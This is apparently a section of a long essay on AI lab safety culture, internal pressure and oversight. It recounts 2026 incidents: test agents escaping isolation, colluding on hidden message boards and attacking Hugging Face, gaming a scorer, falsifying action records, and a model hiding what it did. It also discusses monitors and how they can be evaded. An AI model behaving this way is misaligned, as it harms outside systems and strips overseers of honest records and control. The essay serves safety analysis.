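In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when failure would be fatal. But he thinks Yudkowsky often treats this as if nobody could learn from earlier tries. Researchers can already study alignment failures in toy models. Christiano also expects developers to keep training their systems as they gradually become more intelligent, so the training never has to carry over from a weak system to a very strong one in one jump.

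He doesn't think labs can relax, because they can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so events may not force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less. His argument therefore also supports a strong safety culture, since a lab that can learn from its failures but can make money without doing so needs another reason to make the effort.

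OpenAI has based a policy on a similar view. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which it published in March 2025, contrasts two pictures of progress. In the first, AGI arrives in a sudden jump, and developers can only practise for it by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back. In the second, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now favours the second picture and practises iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps of growing capability, watching how people use and misuse them, and correcting what goes wrong.

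Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputed the history. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that the company had also released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each stage. If he is right, a cautious lab can also learn from deployment. OpenAI itself warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of doom at about 5%, argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that computer security is a poor guide to machine learning. A rocket explodes if you double the size of its fuel tanks at random, while neural networks often survive surprisingly crude changes.

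Security experts also face enemies who adapt, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none. But Pope considers the problem nearly solved if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, because the training process won't adapt to defeat the method. He wrote that users try to trick ChatGPT into misbehaving, but ChatGPT isn't trying to trick itself. He concedes that a badly misaligned AI would be an enemy, but wants developers to avoid creating one.

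A success rate of 99% is less reassuring when several labs use the method many times. If five labs each train ten models that are powerful enough to be lethal, and each model independently has a 1% chance of bad values, the chance that at least one has them is 39%. Pope's point about enemies also leaves part of Yudkowsky's argument unanswered, because a training process that isn't an enemy will still reinforce cheating if cheating earns a high score.

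Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett of MIRI's governance team.) The complaint also matters for a lab's culture, because people who wouldn't be reassured by any result cannot tell a good safety method from a bad one.

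### Where experience may run out

Yudkowsky expects lessons from weak systems to fail when developers most need them. If AI systems begin to behave well only to deceive their developers about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems, the remaining half will appear only after systems have started to hide things. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve it, the later problems won't matter because everyone will already be dead, and if they succeed, they can study the later problems too.

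Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, doubts that gradual progress helps much. Until 2021 he worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Such equipment has to work the first time, in conditions its designers can't fully reproduce. Engineers therefore work out exactly what each part should do in every situation that matters and why they expect it to do so. They run many different tests and compare the measurements with their predictions, which helps reveal problems nobody had thought of.

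These methods need a specification, and AGI doesn't have one. Engineers can specify that a sensor should deliver a measurement every few milliseconds with noise below a certain level. But part of the appeal of AGI is that it could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did, and do things nobody had thought of. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos how to run Amazon's cloud computing business, because no such business existed. A developer could try to specify only what the AGI must never do, such as break the law, but Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to guarantee that it would obey.

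He still considers these methods the bare minimum. At some point AGI systems will have their first real opportunity to seize power permanently, and no safe test can give them that opportunity beforehand. He compares gradual testing to checking whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by first setting off one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful. Seeing nothing happen in those tests wouldn't show that the full bomb was safe.

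One reader suggested that engineers could at least make narrower parts of AI very reliable, for instance by ensuring that a model resists certain hacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. The bomb comparison, however, applies only to developers who don't understand what they are testing. A physicist who knew what would make the atmosphere burn could learn a lot from a small explosion. The disagreement with Christiano is therefore partly about how well researchers can understand AI before it becomes dangerous.

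### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two episodes at OpenAI in 2026 tested these views. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the milder one. Some staff tried a new model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model safer in real use. By the company's account, iterative deployment worked as it should, though only inside the company.

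The other episode was more serious and involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It used AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, and ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them.

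Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for each other. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. The agents also got onto the internet, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's computers.

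The agents seem to have been aiming for a passing score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the right answer through cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got it and were trying to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their results.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some refused to take part, but more than 90% of the agents using the message board as the attack grew soon joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

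OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May a team noticed an agent using a makeshift message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the next incident didn't know how important this was. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal system. The security team repaired it, erasing the messages as a side effect, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had built a new board.

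OpenAI also had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The company wrote in August that it had concentrated this monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Instead, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

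OpenAI then isolated its systems more strictly and extended the monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which its stronger models use tools. It paused some training while making these changes. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that isolation alone is not enough to contain highly capable models.

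Most of this comes from OpenAI itself. The outside investigators, who took no payment, spent a total of six days on its premises and didn't examine its repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### What each side can claim

A pessimist can point to several assumptions that failed. None was absurd, and a project at the memo's adequate level should have written down and checked each one.

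| Assumption | What happened | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate tests can't communicate | About 1,200 shared a message board | Look for messages between agents |
| Agents without internet access stay offline | They found a way out | Sound an alarm at any outside connection |
| Tests need less monitoring than training | Unmonitored tests led to the break-in | Monitor some of every kind of work |
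| An agent gives up on an impossible task | Many kept trying by riskier means | Set impossible tasks on purpose |

Writing such a table after the event is easier than thinking of the assumptions beforehand, which is the rarer skill Yudkowsky called security mindset. The warning in May was also much like the emails to donotreply.com. It was easy to treat as a minor fault because the agent had left notes in the wrong place but hurt nobody.

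MIRI's dialogue advises designers never to run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded. OpenAI had asked its agents to look for ways to break into software, and was relying on other software to contain them. But a lab can't measure how well a model hacks without letting it try, so it can at most make an escape difficult and easy to notice.

An optimist can reply that the world had a warning and survived it. The agents wrote their reasoning in plain language, so investigators could reconstruct what had happened. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during these tests, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI had developed these safeguards for its products but hadn't used them in the tests.

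Pope describes a model that isn't trying to break its own rules, but these agents worked hard to get around their restrictions without any human attacker. They didn't appear to be plotting against humanity, though. Their goal was to pass a test, and Pope could reasonably call that a fault in their training that developers can correct.

The incident doesn't settle whether developers will always be able to learn in this way, because they need honest records to learn from. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. As far as the investigators could see, the agents aimed to fool the scorer, not people, and showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning. If a more capable system falsified both its reasoning and the record of its actions, its developers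 might learn nothing from watching it, and Yudkowsky would be right to be pessimistic about trial and error.

### Safety cases for training

Kokotajlo wants labs to publish safety cases, which could force a lab to examine its assumptions before something goes wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that industries where failures kill people have long used safety cases to argue that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

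The July agents did their damage before anyone deployed them, so a safety case at release would have come too late. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI behaves in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

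Several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal. They would include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Safety would also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

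This is a change since *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, which found no clear commitment to strong safety cases at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. It also turns part of the memo's demand into procedure, because somebody has to write down why a training run should be safe and other people can ask how they know. The automatic pause follows the same principle as Yudkowsky's self-improving AI, which stops until a person approves.

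Yudkowsky's technical lead could insist on a particular design, while OpenAI's managers could only stop a run. Dividing that power among several managers protects the lab if one is careless or leaves, but only if they think independently. In the earlier example, three independent vetoes cut the chance of a bad release from 20% to under 1%. If the managers all share one mistaken belief, the chance stays at 20%.

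It is unclear whether a safety case would have prevented the July break-in. A reviewer who asked how OpenAI knew that its agents couldn't communicate might have uncovered the evidence from May. But OpenAI could also have answered, truthfully, that it had tested the isolation and found it sound. The agents then got through it by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about.

A procedure can make people answer questions, but somebody still has to think of the right ones, and those may have no good answer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. A pessimistic lab that can't write a convincing safety case will take this as a reason not to train the model, while a lab in a hurry may lower its standard until the document passes.

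### What pessimism costs

OpenAI says its work after the July incident brought significant costs and delays to its research. It has since proposed that all labs agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The company's reason, according to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), is that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

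Without such an agreement, the most optimistic lab sets the level of caution. Suppose the true risk of training a certain system is 20%, and five labs estimate it at 5%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 35%, which is right on average. If each lab goes ahead only when its estimate is below 10%, four hold back and the most optimistic one trains the system. With more labs, at least one is more likely to badly underestimate the risk. The pessimistic labs can prevent the training only by persuading the optimistic lab or supporting rules that bind it.

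A pessimistic lab may also struggle to keep staff. Researchers who think alignment is easy will probably prefer an employer that lets them build faster, and some who expect a catastrophe won't want to build AGI anywhere. A lab that required every employee to find alignment terrifying would have to recruit from the few people who do and are still willing to build AGI.

A project that deploys its systems step by step may not need everyone to be so pessimistic. In Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the security expert says that an ordinary paranoid may manage with a simple system by looking up how other people protect theirs. A very novel system needs more than that. A lab some distance behind the leader can therefore copy much of what it needs, provided the leader publishes its safety methods. The leader needs people who can find flaws that nobody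 has seen before, and must give them the authority to stop a run.

Everyone else at the lab needs the more modest habit of reporting strange behaviour even when it has done no harm. The first people to notice the message board in May weren't the ones who later had to deal with it. An engineer doesn't have to expect the end of the world to make such a report, but managers have to treat it as useful even when nothing turns out to be wrong.

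Some of this caution could pay for itself. OpenAI already had software that could have caught the July attack early, and running it on those tests would probably have cost far less than the delays that followed. Even a lab that cares only about speed therefore has reason to guard against accidents it would survive and have to clean up. It has less reason to spend money preventing an accident that nobody would survive, because labs that ignore that danger save money and move faster until the accident happens.

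## Resilience to internal pressure

An engineer's report about a dangerous model helps only if the lab acts on it and sticks to its decision when its investors, managers or staff object. This resilience to internal pressure matters more in today's labs than in Yudkowsky's unanimous project, because the labs' thousands of employees and many investors disagree about the danger.

### Pressure to act, publish, release and keep quiet

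The pivotal-act plan creates pressure to act before it is too late, as Critch warned in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. A lab that never meant to attack anyone avoids most of this pressure. But its leaders may still believe that the world is safer if they stay ahead, and they can use that belief to justify hurrying every new model.

Pressure to publish has also weakened, because a lab's owners now usually want its capability methods kept secret for commercial reasons. The exception is a lab whose owners or staff favour releasing model weights.

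Competition increases the pressure to release, because a company that holds back a finished model may lose customers to a rival. The company has to resist that pressure each time it finishes a model. If it succeeds 95% of the time, it still has about a 40% chance of giving in at least once over ten models.

Pressure to keep quiet about problems grows for similar reasons, since an admitted flaw can frighten customers and attract lawsuits and regulators.

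### OpenAI's board against its staff

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of its six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They told the public little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its chair, and he resigned the same day.

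The directors had a clear legal right to remove Altman. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, wanted him back. By Monday it had offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had helped make the decision to remove Altman, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

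Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The board could remove its chief executive, but it couldn't make anybody work for his replacement. Competition made the employees' threat to leave much stronger. If the lab had been the only AGI project in the world, staff who quit would have had nowhere else to build AGI. Instead, they could expect to continue the same work at a company that already owned the chips. A lab with rivals therefore has less practical power over its staff than the project Yudkowsky imagined.

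None of this shows that the board was right, and it isn't clear that the dismissal was a safety decision. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the directors and misled them about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI after the crisis, concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check these findings.

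The crisis does show how a board can lose. The directors gave the staff no evidence, had not secured a lasting successor, and depended on a supplier that opposed them. A board that wanted to stop a dangerous model would need to address all three problems in advance, or it might lose in the same way even with a much better case.

### The price of leaving OpenAI

The next dispute was over what employees could say after they left. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, which argues for a stronger law. After press coverage, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. But such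 a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did little to help them, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared came from legal conduct.

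They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

The first request matters even if most employees never use the freedom it gives them. Suppose 20 people know about a dangerous flaw and each has a 10% chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one speaks up is 88%. If fear of losing their shares reduces each person's chance to 1%, the chance that anyone speaks up falls to 18%. Secrecy inside the lab has a similar effect. If only three people know about the flaw and each still has a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 27%. Strict research closure therefore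 makes it more important to protect the few people who know.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed some of its own work in the summer of 2026. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it did so because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and because early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule this out. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

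OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI did not quantify the cost of the delay, but it estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the pause put less pressure on sales than a complete halt would have.

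OpenAI did not say who could have ended the pause early. Altman and the company's board presumably could have, since they run the business. The nonprofit's safety committee could then have demanded safeguards or blocked the finished model, but only if it learned that training had resumed.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October.

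The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research described several other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Again, OpenAI was losing time while it decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to continue.

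The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half of the median seven-week lead on the Epoch index. They were only partial, so OpenAI probably lost less than 25 days of progress. Still, they are evidence that a leading lab can accept a delay while competing. But in both cases something had visibly gone wrong, and after Hugging Face the whole industry was watching. It would be harder to stop for six months because of a danger that nobody outside the lab had seen.

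Anthropic also halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer, after its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. It announced these measures in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. As at OpenAI, management could presumably have reversed the decision.

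### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises *The Wall Street Journal*, the model wrote better than its predecessors and could complete more demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

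OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that a model that stays strictly within its limits may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this, so the model OpenAI rejected was better in ways customers would notice.

It also did so one day before its annual developers' conference, when it would normally want something new to show. This makes the decision more impressive, but the commercial loss was limited. OpenAI had launched two other GPT-6 models the week before and promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jain said the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Unless a lab states such a bar as a number or a test, outsiders can't tell whether the lab has lowered it for the next model.

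### Three dismissals in October

Within days of that decision, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with the outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns.

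The researchers deny leaking the information and say they never received a written explanation. They had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. The suspected leak concerned a feature of Astra that might make its processing harder to monitor, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Wang worried that employees would now be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

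OpenAI has not published the details, so nobody outside can tell whether the three passed on secret designs or only discussed how to keep models monitorable. If they passed on designs, OpenAI was enforcing the kind of closure that Yudkowsky demanded, but if not, it punished people for doing their job. Either way, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to discuss may keep quiet.

An approved outside contact would help, because employees could then report a problem without leaking it. That October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them. But it excluded some subjects, including model architectures, because the risk of leaks was high. An Anthropic researcher with the same worry about a new design would still need another way to report it. METR also said OpenAI had redacted some findings from METR's pilot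 review at OpenAI.

### Protection for people who speak up

In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last category would fix much of what the 13 employees complained about, because the danger needn't involve a crime. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

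State protections for AI whistleblowers are uneven. California's frontier AI law of 2025 protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. A Utah bill would have let whistleblowers sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

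Even a good law has limits. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Employees can rarely prove why they were fired, so a law helps more if employers must prove that they would have fired the person anyway. A report may also arrive too late to stop a training run that lasts a few weeks.

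A company can adopt its own policy faster than Congress can pass a law. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. But the company that writes such a policy usually also decides whether an employee has broken it.

### Vetoes and public promises

A safety officer with a veto can stop a run without waiting for a court or a journalist. But under a proposal like OpenAI's, a chief executive who can't overrule a manager's veto may still be able to replace the manager. The veto would be more secure if the manager kept it until a body outside the company's management, such as the nonprofit's safety committee, agreed to the dismissal and published its reasons. The committee would also have to be ready for most of the staff to side with the chief executive, as they did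 against the board in 2023.

Earlier public promises worked fairly well in August. The Preparedness Framework already required a slowdown, so staff who wanted one could point to a written rule, and a manager who disagreed would have had to break it. OpenAI has since repeated that it will slow or stop development when it can't sufficiently safeguard a system. Such a promise is strongest when it has a clear trigger and leaves little room for interpretation. A company can still rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but outsiders will notice and ask why.

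### Selling shares to the public

On 26 October, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The market expected it to raise about $100 billion, and some estimates valued the company at $2 trillion, according to the L.A. Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

On paper, the terms protect Anthropic's leaders from the new investors, since public shareholders will have no say in how the seven founders run the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders hold a special class of share and, together with employees, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Until then, it can't force a pause that the founders and employees oppose.

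Investors can apply pressure without a vote by selling their shares, which makes it harder for the company to raise money and reduces the wealth of employees who own shares. A safety decision that halves the share price might turn staff against it, just as OpenAI's staff turned against Altman's dismissal when it threatened a share sale.

Long contracts for computing power add to this pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available. If the chips stood idle, a two-week pause would cost about $1.4 billion under this contract alone. Anthropic could use some of them to serve customers or do safety research, and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so it could afford a short pause. A long pause would be much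 harder to afford, because he estimates its total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

In his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow down alone. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. An investor who read both statements could reasonably expect the company to keep developing new models despite that risk.

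A listing can make it harder to hide problems, though. A company that misleads shareholders about a serious risk can face lawsuits, and American law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Those rules cover a concealed safety failure only if it matters to investors, and a danger to everyone else may not affect the share price until it is too late. Listing can also temporarily limit what a company says. Anthropic declined to answer the L.A. Times' questions because of the "quiet period" that regulators impose before a share sale.

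Ownership terms are also a poor guide to how a project would handle pressure from a government. In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia during a scandal over a suspected Chinese agent, while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. He returned 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). No AI safety decision was at stake, but a government could lobby an AI lab's directors in the same way.

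### When the pressure is right

A lab that could ignore all its staff and investors would be dangerous too. OpenAI's managers were wrong about the exit agreements, and pressure from employees and the press corrected them. In 2023, the staff may also have been right that four directors were about to wreck the company for poor reasons. Founders who hold most of the votes can make mistakes, including mistakes about safety, that nobody inside the company can stop.

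It helps to ask whether the people applying pressure know something about the danger or only about the cost. An engineer who shows that a test was faulty gives the lab a reason to reconsider a pause, but an investor who points out that the pause costs $100 million a day does not, even if the figure is accurate. By this standard, the 700 signatures at OpenAI were good evidence that the company would collapse without Altman but weak evidence about his honesty, since the board had told the staff almost nothing about its reasons for firing him.

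Continuing wrongly can also do more harm than pausing unnecessarily. A lab that pauses unnecessarily loses money and perhaps its place in the race, while one that wrongly continues may kill people who had no say in the decision. So it is reasonable to let one worried employee start a review but to require new evidence before anyone ends a pause. In a multipolar world, however, each unnecessary pause gives less careful rivals time to catch up. A lab that stopped for every complaint would soon have little influence over them, so staff who want to slow down have to be selective about their objections.

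## Traits that a world of several labs adds to the list

A lab loses much less by pausing if its rivals pause too. Yudkowsky's memo includes no trait that would help a lab arrange a joint pause, because he expected little from coordination. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he argued that a handful of cooperating projects couldn't stop somebody else from building a lethal AGI. Later lists for labs with rivals include several traits that his project didn't need.

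### Three later lists

Bowman wrote his checklist, which Greenblatt thought too relaxed about security, for Anthropic or a company in a similar position. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its alignment teams, offered eight rules in *Principles for the AGI Race*. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed four safeguards for labs whose AI does much of their research. They came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Fudan University and Shanghai AI Lab helped write the paper, so it gives some idea of what Chinese and Western specialists can agree on.

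| Trait in the memo | Bowman | Saunders | Clymer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Kept, with outside referees | Changed: leaders must be accountable | Dropped |
| Research closure | Kept | Weakened: secrecy needs a specific reason | Dropped |
| Opsec | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Common good commitment | Changed: hand the biggest decisions to legitimate institutions | Changed: don't impose large risks on others | Dropped |
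| Alignment mindset | Kept | Kept, as a demand for strong evidence | Kept, as a demand that people understand the lab's systems |
| Resources | Changed: stay close to the frontier | Changed: slow down when far enough ahead | Dropped |
| Main additions | Trusted outside referees, stronger defences in society | A way out of the race, negotiation with rivals | Early warnings to governments |

Bowman also wants a lab's safety policy to pass what he calls the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses most fears about AGI. A policy passes if another company could adopt it, put a sceptic like LeCun in charge of it, and still behave safely, or at least fail where everyone could see it. A lab with rivals needs rules that work for people who don't share its fears, but the safety of the memo's adequate project depends on what its leaders and staff believe, so it would do badly on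 this test.

Saunders defines a lab as racing when it does something harmful and justifies it by saying that the world is better off if it wins. He wants such a lab to write down in advance when it would stop, and to check how close its rivals really are. A competitor just behind may have kept up by copying, in which case it may be unable to overtake. He thinks a lab could leave the race without stopping all work, by switching from making its models more intelligent to making the existing ones more reliable.

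Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence a lab might offer that a system is safe. The best would be mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, and the worst is "vibes", a general feeling that the system is probably fine. He puts little trust in a system whose developers have patched dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, since they can't know how many similar faults remain.

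Clymer and colleagues tie their safeguards to two thresholds. A lab reaches the first when giving up its AI agents would slow its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, staff should still understand how the lab trains and tests its systems, and the lab should be able to detect agents that use its computers for unauthorised work. The second threshold is AI that, with only a handful of people helping, could within about a year improve itself or other systems to the point where they could kill tens of millions. Before then, the lab should be able to resist very well-equipped thieves and should quickly tell its government about any catastrophic risk it discovers. Most of these measures take more than two years to prepare, according to the paper, so a lab needs to start well before it reaches the threshold.

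### Letting outsiders check

A project planning a pivotal act had good reason to keep inspectors out, because one of them might reveal the plan to the rivals it was meant to stop. A lab that wants its rivals to slow down has to let outsiders check its claims, because those rivals have no reason to take its word. Bowman hoped for independent organisations so widely trusted that any developer who avoided them would look suspicious. He thought Anthropic could do little to create one, because such an organisation shouldn't depend on the companies it judges.

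Outside testers used to examine mainly the finished model, which is too late to catch dangers that arise inside a lab. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testers also can't tell whether the lab monitors all its agents or how it responds to an alarm. A model may also behave better because it recognises the test.

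Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that these evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims. For instance, an evaluator can disprove a lab's claim that it monitors every agent by finding one unmonitored agent. Someone who had checked such a claim at OpenAI in June might have discovered that nobody was watching the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

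In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to let in evaluators of this kind. By mid-October, Anthropic was working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish their conclusions.

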